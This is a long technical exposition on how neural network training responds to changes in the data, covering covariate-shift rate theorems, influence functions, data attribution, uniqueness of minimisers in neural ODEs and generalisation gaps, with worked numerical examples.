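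Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the curvature term vanishes to order τ² at the minimum, leaving only the gradient penalty. Averaging over the labels at x replaces f(x) − y in the curvature term with f(x) − g(x), where g(x) is the mean label. If the network is flexible enough, the f that minimises the noisy loss differs from g only by order τ². The curvature term multiplies this difference by another τ², so it is of order τ⁴. Individual errors need not be small, because only their average at each x matters.

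The argument holds only if the noise is weak, the network is smooth and flexible, and there is a great deal of data. With few examples, the mean label at each x is unknown, and a flexible network can fit the individual labels instead. For classifiers trained with the cross-entropy loss, Bishop derives a similar penalty, |∇f|² divided by f(1 − f), where f is the predicted probability. For a given gradient, this penalty is about 25 times as large at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5.

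### What theorems from 2026 guarantee

Under covariate shift, let r(x) be the factor by which input x becomes more frequent, and suppose it never exceeds some number Γ. Then for any fixed network,

∫ (f − g)² dν′ ≤ Γ ∫ (f − g)² dν,

where both integrals run over the inputs. A network that is close to the true rule on the training inputs is therefore close to it on the new inputs as well, up to the factor Γ. In high dimensions Γ can be huge. With 100 independent features, each of which has a ratio of at most 1.1, Γ can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

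Kengne and Mossa Ockegna (2026), in *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift*, prove how fast this error falls as the training sample grows. Their rule g has smoothness s (roughly, s bounded derivatives) on a bounded region in d dimensions. They use losses that are less sensitive to outliers than the squared error, and a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. The training examples may also depend on each other, as in a time series. If r is bounded, ordinary training without weights reaches a mean squared error on the new inputs of order

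n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate even without a shift. The shift affects only the constant, which may of course be as large as Γ.

If r is unbounded and only its mean square is finite, their bound has half the exponent. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving the error bound takes about 11 times as many examples in the bounded case and 128 times as many in the unbounded one. They also analyse training with weights r cut off at a threshold, and show that the rate approaches the best possible one as higher moments of r are assumed to be finite. When only the mean square is finite, the bound for weighted training has the same halved exponent. For higher moments, Hölder's inequality gives unweighted training the same improvement, because the networks' outputs are bounded. These results therefore do not establish that weighting is better.

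Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, consider training data from several sources that share one rule but differ in their input distributions and noise. They find that source j, with nⱼ examples, counts as

nⱼ / ((1 + ρⱼ) sⱼ²)

examples, where sⱼ² is its noise variance and ρⱼ measures how widely the ratio r between the new inputs and source j varies. Suppose one source has 10,000 examples, no shift and a noise variance of 1, while another has 50,000 examples, ρ = 4 and a noise variance of 2. They count as 10,000 and 5,000 examples. The larger source is worth half as much as the smaller one, but adding it still helps.

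The error falls as the total count to the power −2p/(2p + K), up to logarithmic factors. The rule is a composition of functions that each have smoothness p and at most K inputs, so having many inputs does not make a rule much harder to learn if its structure is simple. Xu and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Their optimal method weights the examples using the exact ratios and noise variances. A second version estimates both from the data and achieves the same rate under further conditions, including that the ratio estimates are accurate enough.

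Both papers assume that the rule stays the same and that the training distribution covers every region where the new inputs can occur. They analyse networks that minimise the training objective exactly, and prove nothing about whether gradient descent finds such networks.

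## How the best achievable loss and the best network change

If we retrain the network after the data changes, we care about the lowest loss that any network can reach on the new data and the network that reaches it.

Let P(m) be a penalty on complicated networks, such as a multiple of the squared weights or the entropy term of noisy training, and write

J(m, ν) = R(m, ν) + P(m) and V(ν) = min over m of J(m, ν).

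The optimal value V(ν) is the lowest risk that any network can achieve under the distribution ν, and a network m* that achieves it is a minimiser. The risk of a fixed network is linear in ν, but V can be nonlinear because the best network may change with ν.

### One network for two populations

Mix two populations ν₀ and ν₁ with shares 1 − ε and ε. For each network m, the objective on the mixture is the weighted average of its objectives on the two populations, so

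V((1 − ε)ν₀ + εν₁) = min over m of [(1 − ε) J(m, ν₀) + ε J(m, ν₁)] ≥ (1 − ε) V(ν₀) + ε V(ν₁).

The inequality holds because a single network used for both populations cannot do better on either one than the best network for that population alone. The best achievable loss V is therefore concave under reweighting, as is any minimum of linear functions. The proof does not depend on the network's design.

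In the example of linear layers with the target y = 2x and a penalty on the weights, the best achievable loss V is about 0.371 for inputs of variance 1 and 0.451 for inputs of variance 4. An equal mixture of the two populations has variance 2.5 and a V of 0.434, whereas two separate networks, one for each population, would average 0.411. This comparison assumes that we know both distributions and can tell which population each input comes from. With small samples, one network trained on the pooled data may do better than two networks each trained on half of it.

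V need not be concave in the positions of the inputs. If the only available network is f(x) = x and the data consist of one example with input 0 and label 0, moving the input to h raises V from 0 to h², which is convex in h.

### A bound on the change in V

A fixed network's risk changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance. To get a similar bound for V, we need one constant K that works for every admissible network. Suppose we have it, so that |J(m, ν) − J(m, ν′)| ≤ K · W₂(ν, ν′) for all m. The best network for ν then has an objective of at most V(ν) + K · W₂(ν, ν′) on ν′, and the best network for ν′ can only do better. Exchanging the roles of ν and ν′ gives

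|V(ν) − V(ν′)| ≤ K · W₂(ν, ν′).

E and colleagues find such a K for neural ODEs. They assume that the layer function, the penalty and the final loss are bounded and Lipschitz in the representation, with constants that do not depend on the weights. Two inputs that start a distance d apart then end at most d · e^(LT) apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the layer function and T is the total depth. Pairing the examples of ν and ν′ by an optimal transport plan and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. The constant can be large, since e^(LT) is about 148 for L = 1 and T = 5. For ordinary layers, such as tanh(θx), the assumption holds only if the weights stay within a bounded set, because the slope in x grows with θ.

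Daudin and Delarue prove that V is locally Lipschitz in W₂ without limiting the weights, for networks with a distribution of neurons in each layer and an entropy penalty. The Lipschitz constant may grow with the second moment of the data. They need no limit because the entropy penalty of a best network is at most a constant times one plus that second moment, which rules out networks with very large weights.

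### To first order, refitting does not matter

When ν changes slightly, the loss of the network that was best before the change and the lowest achievable loss change at the same rate. This is the envelope theorem, which has a short proof for reweighting.

Let ν_ε = (1 − ε)ν₀ + εν₁, and let m_ε be a minimiser for ν_ε. The old network m₀ is still available after the change, so V rises by at most as much as the objective of m₀ does. The new network m_ε was already available before the change, so V rises by at least as much as the objective of m_ε does. In formulas,

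ε ∫ ℓ(m_ε, z) (ν₁ − ν₀)(dz) ≤ V(ν_ε) − V(ν₀) ≤ ε ∫ ℓ(m₀, z) (ν₁ − ν₀)(dz).

If m_ε approaches m₀ as ε shrinks, and the average losses converge with it, both bounds have the same slope. The functional derivative of V is therefore

δV/δν(z) = ℓ(m*, z) − R(m*, ν),

exactly as for a fixed network m*. The same reasoning covers moves, with the gradient of the loss in x in place of the loss.

Take the rule y = x² and the network f(x) = θx, with no penalty and with Gaussian inputs of mean 1 and variance s. The squared error is

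(1 + 6s + 3s²) − 2θ(1 + 3s) + θ²(1 + s),

and the best weight is θ = (1 + 3s)/(1 + s). At s = 1 the best weight is 2 and the loss is 2. The table shows what happens when the variance rises.

| Variance s | Loss with the old weight, θ = 2 | Best weight | Loss after refitting | Gain from refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.43 | 2.048 | 2.425 | 0.005 |
| 1.2 | 2.92 | 2.091 | 2.902 | 0.018 |
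| 2 | 9 | 2.333 | 8.667 | 0.333 |

At s = 1 both losses rise at a rate of 4 per unit of variance. When the variance goes from 1 to 1.1, the loss at the old weights goes up by 0.43, and refitting recovers about 0.005 of that. Doubling the change in variance roughly quadruples the reduction from refitting. In general, refitting lowers the loss by about ½ bᵀH⁻¹b, where b is the gradient of the new objective at the old weights and H is its matrix of second derivatives there. Here b = −0.2 and H = 4.2, which gives 0.0048.

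Retraining can still help after small changes. If the old network fits the data perfectly, its loss may rise only to second order, and refitting can then remove all of the increase. For example, let y = x and f(x) = θx, and stretch every input by 10% while keeping its label. If the original inputs have mean square 1, the old weight θ = 1 now has a squared-error loss of 0.01, and the new weight θ = 1/1.1 has a loss of 0. Refitting helps little when most of the new loss comes from errors that no available network can avoid.

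### The influence function

V hides most of the movement of the minimiser. To find that movement, consider a network with finitely many parameters θ, and add a small multiple ε of the loss on one example z to the objective. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero. Moving the parameters by dθ changes the old gradient by H dθ, and the added term contributes ε∇ℓ(θ*, z), so

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, z).

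Statisticians call this the influence function of z. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), it comes from Hampel and Cook's work in robust statistics in the 1970s.

In the example with y = x² and s = 1, an example at x has influence x²(x − 2)/2 on the weight. The influence is zero at x = 0 and x = 2, where the line 2x passes through the data. It is −0.5 at x = 1 and 4.5 at x = 3, so the example at 3 has nine times as large an effect. If 1% of the data moves to x = 3, the formula predicts a weight of 2.045, and the true value is 2.043. For 10% it predicts 2.45 and the true value is 2.33, and for 50% it predicts 4.25 and the true value is 2.82. The influence function is a derivative, so its predictions get worse as the reweighting grows.

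Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* and extended them to shifted inputs. Replacing a training example z with a shifted copy that has the same label changes the parameters approximately in proportion to the influence of the copy minus the influence of z. For a small shift, this difference is approximately −H⁻¹ times the derivative of ∇ℓ with respect to the input, times the shift, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters.

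Shifting an input can change the best weight in opposite directions, depending on whether the label changes too. In the example, if a small share p of the data at x = 2 shifts right by h and keeps its label of 4, the weight changes by about −2ph. If the label instead follows the rule y = x², the weight changes by about +2ph. The example at x = 2 has no influence before the shift, so a small change in its frequency has no first-order effect on the weight, but a small change in its position does.

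A wide two-layer network trained with noise has a similar formula. Its minimiser m* is proportional to exp(−u/λ), where u is the penalised effect of adding neurons at each point, so a small change δu changes m* by

δm = −(m*/λ) · (δu − average of δu over m*).

Neurons become rarer where u has risen most, and their distribution shifts more when the noise is weak. Part of δu comes directly from the new data, and the rest comes from the change in the network's output, which depends on δm. Finding δm therefore requires solving a linear equation, which corresponds to multiplying by H⁻¹. For a two-layer network, this equation has exactly one solution because the objective is strictly convex in m.

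### Predicting the effect of removing an example

Removing one of n training examples amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the parameters should change by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, z)/n. The dot product of this change with the gradient of the loss on a test example predicts the change in that loss without retraining.

Koh and Liang showed that H⁻¹ matters in this prediction, using a classifier that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. When they left it out, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image harmful, but when they included it, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful. H measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises when the parameters change, so an unusual example has a large effect if it moves the parameters in a direction where the other examples vary little.

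Inverting H directly is impractical for a large network because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient, using only products of H with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They need to approximate this product only once per test example to score all the training examples.

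They then checked the predictions by retraining. For a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 MNIST images, they picked a misclassified test image and removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss. The predicted and actual changes in the loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network with its 100 most influential images, but retrained it from the already trained weights. That test shows how the network changes near those weights, but not what training from scratch would produce.

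### Reliability in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the objective is smooth and strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Deep networks meet none of these conditions, and H is not invertible in general. For example, a ReLU neuron a max(w · x, 0) gives the same output if we multiply w by any positive number and divide a by the same number. Without a penalty, the loss is therefore flat in that direction, and H has an eigenvalue of zero.

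*IMU* (2025), a paper on making networks forget training data, summarises an empirical study by Basu and others. They found that the accuracy of influence estimates depends on a network's architecture, depth, width, parameterisation and regularisation, and that the estimates often fail to predict the effect of retraining. Later papers have defended the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a useful diagnostic for finding the training examples behind an error, but warns that the linear approximation can fail when retraining would change the parameters a lot.

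The effect of removing many examples at once is even harder to estimate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the first-order estimate can then be inaccurate, as it is in the example when half of the data moves to x = 3. They add a second-order term, which brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining for linear models, across groups of different sizes and types.

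The other approach is to differentiate the training procedure itself, known as unrolled differentiation. Let r be the sensitivity of the current parameters to lowering the weight of example z. Under gradient descent with small steps, r starts at zero and obeys

dr/ds = −H r + ∇ℓ(θ, z),

where s is training time and H and ∇ℓ are evaluated at the current parameters. If H and ∇ℓ stay constant and H is positive definite, r tends to H⁻¹∇ℓ, which is the influence function with its sign reversed because the weight goes down. Along a direction of curvature κ, however, r reaches only (1 − e^(−κs))/κ times the gradient by time s. With κ = 0.01 and s = 10 this factor is 9.5, while the influence function uses 100. The influence function therefore exaggerates the response in nearly flat directions, where training has not had time to settle. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector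 Products* (2025) also notes that unrolled differentiation does not need training to have converged.

Random starting weights and random batches complicate the comparison with retraining, because two runs on the same data give different networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat the data set as determining a probability distribution over trained networks. (The distribution m, by contrast, describes the neurons inside one network.) Removing an example shifts this distribution over networks, and looking only at the change in its mean can miss important effects. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one example moved the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. In a test on a data set about concrete, unrolled differentiation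 predicted the distribution of retrained networks better than assuming no change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under some conditions but without assuming convexity, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the randomness by asking how one specific network would have turned out if its training data had been different. With the starting weights and the order of the batches fixed, the trained network is a deterministic function of how much weight each training example gets. MAGIC differentiates a prediction with respect to these example weights through the whole training run, then uses the derivative to estimate linearly how the prediction would change. This nearly perfectly predicted the effect of removing data in language and image models. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*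 (2026), one such derivative predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, and computing it with the REPLAY algorithm takes about as much computation as the training run. However, each prediction we want to explain needs its own derivative.

These results suggest that first-order prediction works in deep networks if we differentiate the training process. They concern the network that a given run produces. That network may be far from the minimiser of J, which may not have a derivative with respect to the input distribution.

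### When the best network jumps

Suppose only two networks are available. One outputs 1 for every input and the other outputs −1. A share w of the examples has the label 1, and the rest have the label −1. With the squared error, the first network has risk 4(1 − w) and the second has risk 4w, so

V = 4 · min(w, 1 − w).

The best achievable loss V is concave and Lipschitz in w, but it has a kink at w = 1/2, rising at a rate of 4 on the left and falling at a rate of 4 on the right. V is 1.96 at both w = 0.49 and w = 0.51, but the best output for every input changes from −1 to 1 between them. Because of this jump, the best network has no derivative with respect to w at w = 1/2. The envelope theorem also fails there, since its proof requires the new minimiser to be close to the old one.

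The jump would disappear if we could average the two networks. The best constant output would then be 2w − 1, which changes smoothly with w, and V would be 4w(1 − w). A two-layer network can average in this way by pooling neurons, but a deep network cannot. With the entropy term, the two-layer network has one minimiser for every ν.

A small deep example also has two best networks. Its layers have the form θσ(x), where x is a point in the plane, θ is a 2 × 2 matrix and σ applies tanh to each coordinate. We train it on a single input (1, 0) with the label (−1, 0) and a weak penalty on the squared weights. No path can cross the origin, because σ(0) = 0 and a point there would never move. The best path therefore goes around the origin, and its mirror image in the horizontal axis is just as good. If we move the input slightly up, only the path that starts upwards is best, and if we move it slightly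 down, only its mirror image is. An arbitrarily small change in the data can therefore switch the best network from one to the other.

### The optimal value at every depth

At any depth t of a neural ODE, including the input, the optimal value V_t(ν) is the lowest loss that the layers from t onwards can reach when the representations and labels at t have distribution ν. If we cut off the first layers of a best network, the remaining layers are still optimal for the representations that reach them, because otherwise we could replace them with better ones and improve the whole network. By this dynamic programming principle, V_t(ν) is the minimum, over the weights between t and a later depth t′, of the penalty on those layers plus V_t′ at the distribution they produce.

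Letting t′ approach t turns the principle into a differential equation, which E and colleagues derive as the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of deep learning:

−∂V_t(ν)/∂t = min over θ of ∫ [ ∇ₓ(δV_t/δν)(x, y) · b(x, θ) + r(x, θ) ] ν(dx, dy).

The first term in the brackets is the rate at which the layer's velocity b changes the remaining loss, and the second is the layer's penalty r. The best layer minimises their sum. At the output, V_T(ν) is the average final loss, and the equation determines V at all earlier depths.

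The solution includes a rule for choosing weights. For each depth and each distribution that might arrive there, it gives the best θ. Take one-dimensional layers b = θx with a penalty on the squared speed and a total depth of 1, and let k be the slope of the best linear prediction of the label from the current representation. With a depth of h remaining, the final factor a should minimise (a − k)² + (a − 1)²/h, and moving at constant speed then gives

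θ = (k − 1)/(1 + h).

If the labels are y = 2x₀ for inputs x₀, then k = 2 and h = 1 at the input, so θ = 0.5. Halfway through the network, the representations have grown to 1.25x₀, k has fallen to 1.6, and θ = 0.4.

Ordinary training stores only this sequence of weights. E and colleagues contrast it with a network that uses the rule to adjust its weights to the input distribution. Suppose that, after training, all inputs double but keep their labels, so that x₀ becomes 2x₀ and its label is still 2x₀. The stored weights still multiply by 1.5, so the output is 3x₀. The rule gives k = 1 and θ = 0, which leaves the inputs unchanged and gives zero loss.

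The rule depends on the joint distribution of representations and labels, but a network in use usually has no labels. Solving the equation everywhere is also infeasible for realistic problems, because the unknown is a function on the space of all data distributions. E and colleagues suggest solving it only near the training distribution and using the rule for transfer to similar tasks, where a few labels may be available.

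The equation also contains a derivative of V, and V has no derivative at a kink. E and colleagues therefore use viscosity solutions. At each kink, these replace V with smooth functions that touch it from above or below, and each function must satisfy an inequality. Under the assumptions of their Lipschitz bound, they prove that V is the only viscosity solution. This characterises the best loss completely, whereas the maximum principle gives only conditions that a best network must satisfy.

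E and colleagues add that the best weights are unique if the minimum over θ in the equation always has a single solution, and they give layers of the form θσ(x) with a squared penalty as an example. The two mirror-image paths around the origin are a counterexample. The best θ is unique for a given derivative of V, but V has no single derivative at a kink. The two paths correspond to different derivatives there, so the best network may not be unique even when V is.

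### Most data distributions have one best network

How common are such kinks? Daudin and Delarue answer this for neural ODEs with a distribution of neurons m_t in every layer and an entropy penalty of strength λ relative to a fixed prior, in a paper they revised in September 2026. Their theorem assumes the following:

- Each neuron's contribution φ(θ, x) is smooth, with limits on its growth, and is zero when θ = 0. Neurons a σ(w · x + b) qualify if σ is tanh or the logistic function.
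- The neurons can approximate any continuous function that vanishes at infinity, which tanh and logistic neurons can.
- The prior density falls at least as fast as exp(−c|θ|⁴) for some c > 0, with a matching convexity condition.
- The final loss is smooth and grows at most quadratically, as the squared error does, and the data have a finite third moment.

Daudin and Delarue prove that the pairs of starting depth and data distribution with a unique and stable minimiser form an open and dense set. Dense means that every pair has such a pair arbitrarily close to it, and open means that any pair close enough to one of these also has a unique and stable minimiser. Starting later amounts to using a shallower network, so moving to a nearby pair may mean using a slightly shallower network as well as slightly different data.

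A minimiser is stable if the second derivative of the objective is positive in every direction, which at a minimiser is equivalent to H in the influence function being invertible. A unique minimiser can fail this condition. The function θ⁴ has a single minimum at 0, but its second derivative there is zero, and adding the small term −0.004θ moves the minimum to 0.1.

If distributions converge in W₂ to a distribution ν with a unique minimiser, stable or not, their best networks converge to the best network for ν. The best network therefore changes continuously with the data on the open and dense set. Daudin and Delarue also expect V to be smoother there, but they have not yet proved it, and they do not expect V to be differentiable everywhere.

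"Open and dense" is weaker than "almost all" in the sense of probability. Tiny intervals around every fraction on a line form an open and dense set, yet their total length can be as small as we like. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a randomly chosen data distribution has several best networks, though some slight change to the problem would leave only one.

#### The idea of the proof

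The mirror-image paths around the origin already differ in the first layer, since one starts upwards and the other downwards. Daudin and Delarue show that two different best networks always have different neurons in the first layer.

At a minimum of the objective, the parameter distribution m_t at depth t is proportional to the prior times exp(−g_t/λ), where g_t(θ) is the average of φ(θ, x) · p over the data and p is each example's sensitivity. If two best networks have the same first layer, their functions g are equal at that layer for every θ. Because the neurons can approximate any function, these averages determine the mean sensitivity at each input x. The two networks therefore start with the same representations and mean sensitivities. Both quantities follow differential equations in depth that have only one solution from a given start, so the two networks are identical at every depth.

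Suppose we cut a thin slice of layers from the input end of any best network for any data distribution ν. By dynamic programming, the remaining layers are best for the distribution that reaches them. They are also the unique minimiser for that distribution, because attaching a different, equally good choice to the slice would give a second best network for ν with the same first layer as the original, and by the previous step the two networks would be identical. A similar argument for small perturbations shows that this minimiser is stable. The thinner the slice, the closer the problem for the remaining layers is to the original one, so the set is dense.

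The proof that the set is open is by contradiction. If problems with two best networks came arbitrarily close to a problem in the set, the differences between each problem's two networks, scaled to a fixed size, would converge to a direction in which the second derivative is zero, which stability rules out.

#### What the theorem implies for training

Near a stable minimiser, Daudin and Delarue prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Let D(m) be the relative entropy of m_t with respect to m*_t, added up over the depth, and let I(m) be the squared gradient, which is the rate at which the objective falls during training. For every compact subset of the open and dense set there are constants r, c > 0 such that

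D(m) ≤ r² implies I(m) ≥ c · (J(m, ν) − V(ν)).

As long as training stays in this neighbourhood, the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−cs), where s is training time. Daudin and Delarue also show that the minimiser is the only point in some neighbourhood where the gradient vanishes. This should keep a run that starts close enough from leaving, though they outline this step without a full proof.

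The inequality holds for any λ > 0, even if the network fits the data poorly or the labels are far from any function of the inputs. Some earlier convergence results need a small loss. But the proof gives no values for r and c, so it doesn't show how close to the minimiser training must start, and a random start is unlikely to be close.

The entropy term is essential to the argument because it gives the minimiser the exponential form from which the proof recovers the sensitivities, and because it provides the log-Sobolev inequality used to bound I. The constants and the open and dense set depend on λ, and Daudin and Delarue do not control them as λ goes to zero. The entropy term is also not sufficient by itself, since some other problems with an entropy term have minimisers that violate the inequality.

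The assumptions also exclude common choices such as ReLU, which is unbounded and not smooth at zero. A Gaussian prior, which corresponds to the usual penalty on squared weights, decays too slowly for neurons with a trainable output weight, although the analysis could allow it for layers of the form σ(Ax + b), where σ acts on each coordinate. Cutting off an arbitrarily thin slice of layers has no obvious counterpart in a network with a finite number of layers, so Daudin and Delarue propose treating real networks as approximations of the continuous one.

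## Generalisation as sensitivity to the training sample

A trained network usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on new ones. Let mₙ be the network that training produces from a sample νₙ of n examples, and let ν be the true distribution. The generalisation gap is

R(mₙ, ν) − R(mₙ, νₙ),

and overfitting means that this gap is large.

If we choose a network before drawing the sample, its gap averages zero over samples, because each example is a fresh draw from ν. The gap still varies from sample to sample, and its standard deviation is the standard deviation of the loss divided by √n. The average gap becomes positive only because mₙ depends on νₙ. Overfitting is a response to the particular way νₙ differs from ν, and we can study it with the same derivatives as any other change in the data.

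### The best training loss is too low on average

For a fixed network m, the objective J(m, νₙ) averages J(m, ν) over samples, since the risk is linear in the data distribution and the penalty does not involve the data. The optimal value V(νₙ) is at most J(m, νₙ) for every m. Taking averages and then choosing the best m for ν gives

E V(νₙ) ≤ V(ν).

Because V is concave and the random samples νₙ average to ν, the expected lowest training objective, E V(νₙ), cannot exceed the lowest population objective, V(ν). Concavity also implies that E V(νₙ) never falls as n grows. A sample of n + 1 examples is an equal mixture of the n + 1 smaller samples that each leave out one example, so its lowest training objective is at least the average of theirs.

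The network mₙ can do no better on the true distribution ν than the best network for ν, so J(mₙ, ν) ≥ V(ν). The penalty is the same in J(mₙ, ν) and J(mₙ, νₙ), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The expected gap is therefore at least V(ν) − E V(νₙ), which is never negative. The argument holds for every architecture, but it assumes that training reaches the minimum.

Suppose the network can output only a constant, the loss is the squared error, and the labels have variance s². The best constant for a sample of n examples is the mean of their labels. Its expected training loss is s²(1 − 1/n), and its expected loss on new data is s²(1 + 1/n), while the best possible loss is s². With s² = 1 and n = 10, these are 0.9, 1.1 and 1. The expected gap between the training loss and the loss on new data is 2s²/n.

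### Swapping one example

Aminian and colleagues express the gap through a change to a single example, following an approach that Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002. Draw one more example z′ from ν, and let mₙ′ be the network trained on the same sample with z₁ replaced by z′. The example z′ is new to mₙ, so the average loss of mₙ on z′ is the expected population risk. But mₙ′ trained on z′, so its average loss there is the expected empirical risk. Therefore

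E[gap] = E[ ℓ(mₙ, z′) − ℓ(mₙ′, z′) ].

The expected generalisation gap is the average amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on that example. A lookup table that stores every training label and guesses on other inputs has a large gap at any sample size, since storing an example reduces its loss to zero.

Since the swap moves a mass of only 1/n, the neurons of a network that depends smoothly on the data react by about 1/n times the functional derivative δm/δν, and the loss on z′ then reacts to the change in the neurons through δℓ/δm. Aminian and colleagues combine the two derivatives into

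E[gap] = (1/n) E[h], with h ≈ ∫ δℓ/δm(z′, θ) [ δm/δν(z₁) − δm/δν(z′) ](dθ).

The identity holds for every n with the exact h, which averages the derivatives along the mixtures between the two samples and between the two networks. The gap is of order 1/n as long as the average of h stays bounded. For the lookup table, replacing one example changes the loss on that example by a fixed amount, so the corresponding factor would be of order n.

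For a network with finitely many parameters, the influence function gives the reaction to the swap. To first order,

E[gap] ≈ (1/n) trace(H⁻¹C),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective and C is the covariance matrix of the gradient ∇ℓ(θ*, z) across examples. The gap is large if individual examples pull the parameters strongly in directions where the objective is nearly flat. In the example with a constant output, C = 4s² and H = 2, so the formula gives 2s²/n, which is exact.

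### Order 1/n for two-layer networks

To bound h, Aminian and colleagues consider a network that minimises the empirical risk plus λ times the relative entropy of m with respect to a prior distribution. As in noisy training, the neurons' direct response to a change in the data is proportional to 1/λ, and the resulting change in the network's output affects the neurons in turn. Because the loss is convex in m, this feedback opposes the direct response, so the total response stays bounded.

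They prove that |E[gap]| ≤ C/(nλ) for networks with one hidden layer under the following conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from ν, which has a finite eighth moment.
- The loss is nonnegative and convex in the output, grows at most quadratically, and has a bounded second derivative. The squared error qualifies.
- A neuron's output grows at most linearly with the input and quadratically with its parameters. ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and step functions all qualify.
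- The negative logarithm of the prior density grows faster than the eighth power of the size of the parameters.
- The network is infinitely wide and is the exact minimiser of the regularised objective.

The theorem covers activation functions with kinks or jumps because it uses only the effect of adding neurons at a point, not of moving them. The condition on the prior is much more restrictive in practice and excludes even the Gaussian prior.

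Doubling λ halves the bound, but the actual gap may depend much less on λ. If we add a penalty λθ² to the problem with a constant output θ, the expected gap is 2s²/(n(1 + λ)). This gap tends to 2s²/n as λ goes to zero, while a bound proportional to 1/λ goes to infinity.

The 1/n rate is also a rate for the average gap over many samples. For a single sample, Aminian and colleagues bound the mean squared gap by a multiple of 1/n if ν has a finite sixteenth moment, so the typical gap is at most of order n^(−1/2). In the constant-output example with Gaussian labels of variance 1 and n = 100, the average gap is 0.02 and the gap's standard deviation is about 0.14. Earlier high-probability bounds for two-layer networks are also of order n^(−1/2). They bound the gap for a single sample, so the 1/n rate for the average does not replace them.

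A small gap is not sufficient for a good network, since a very large λ makes the gap tiny and leaves the network close to its prior. Suppose some distribution of neurons fits the training data perfectly and has relative entropy K with respect to the prior. The minimiser's training risk is then at most λK, and its expected population risk is at most

C/(nλ) + λK.

The best choice is λ = √(C/(nK)), which gives a population risk of at most 2√(CK/n). Four times as much data halves this bound. But the 1/√n rate requires K to stay bounded as the sample grows. If the labels are noisy, a network that fits all of them must become more complicated with every example, so we would expect K to grow with n.

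### Kinks slow the rate

How fast E V(νₙ) approaches V(ν) depends on how smooth V is. The table gives expected squared errors over random samples for two cases, one where the network must output 1 or −1 for every input and one where it may output any constant. In both cases, half the examples have the label 1 and half have −1.

| Allowed outputs | n | Training loss | Loss on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
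| 1 or −1 | 100 | 1.841 | 2 | 0.159 |
| 1 or −1 | 10,000 | 1.984 | 2 | 0.016 |
| Any constant | 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Any constant | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0001 | 0.0002 |

If only two outputs are possible, V as a function of the share w of examples with label 1 has the kink at w = 1/2 described earlier, and the gap falls by a factor of ten with a hundred times as much data. If every constant output is possible, V is smooth in w, and the gap falls by a factor of a hundred with the same increase in data.

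If V is twice differentiable, we can expand V(νₙ) around ν. The first-order term is the sample average of ℓ(m*, z) − R(m*, ν), where m* is the best network for ν. It is typically of size n^(−1/2), but its expectation is zero. The second-order term is a sum over pairs of examples, each with weight 1/n². Pairs of different examples have expectation zero because the examples are independent, so only the n pairs of an example with itself contribute to the expectation. Their total is of order 1/n in any dimension, though its size depends on the second derivative of V.

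If V is only Lipschitz, this expansion is not available, and we have just the bound |V(νₙ) − V(ν)| ≤ K · W₁(νₙ, ν). Even when ν is a distribution on two points, W₁(νₙ, ν) is of order n^(−1/2), and W₂(νₙ, ν) is of order n^(−1/4). For smooth distributions in d ≥ 3 dimensions, W₁(νₙ, ν) is of order n^(−1/d). A Lipschitz bound therefore gives at best order n^(−1/2), and the gap does fall this slowly at the kink in the table.

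A kink slows the rate only if ν lies on or near it. If the share w is 0.51, the sampling error in w exceeds the distance to the kink until n reaches about 2,500. As n grows beyond that, the best output on the sample is increasingly likely to be the best output under ν, and the gap shrinks much faster.

This matters for the open and dense set of problems on which, as Daudin and Delarue prove, neural ODEs with an entropy penalty have one stable best network. Their theorem gives no rate at which the best network for the sample approaches the best network for ν, and they do not address generalisation bounds. They expect V to be smoother on this set, but this is still unproved. If V were twice differentiable near ν with a bounded second derivative, the expansion would suggest an average difference of order 1/n. It would still be unclear how large n must be, since the theorem does not give the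 distance from ν to the nearest data distribution with several best networks.

### Deep networks

The two-layer bound relies on convexity in m, which does not hold for deep networks. Researchers have instead used either an assumption about one particular solution or strong regularisation.

E and colleagues compare solutions of the three coupled equations from the maximum principle, once for ν and once for νₙ. Let θ* be a solution for ν. They call it stable if, within some distance of θ*, two choices of weights differ by at most a constant times the difference between their average gradients. The gradient for νₙ at θ* is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so it is of order n^(−1/2). A correction similar to a step of Newton's method then leads from θ* to a nearby solution θₙ for the sample. For small s, the probability that θₙ is further than a constant times s from θ* is at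 most

4 exp(−n s²/(K₁ + K₂ s)).

The layer function must be bounded. The layer function, the penalty and the final loss must all have bounded and Lipschitz first and second derivatives, but the penalty need not be strong. The weights can be any bounded function of depth, so the network has infinitely many parameters. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, but the constants may depend on the dimension and the total depth.

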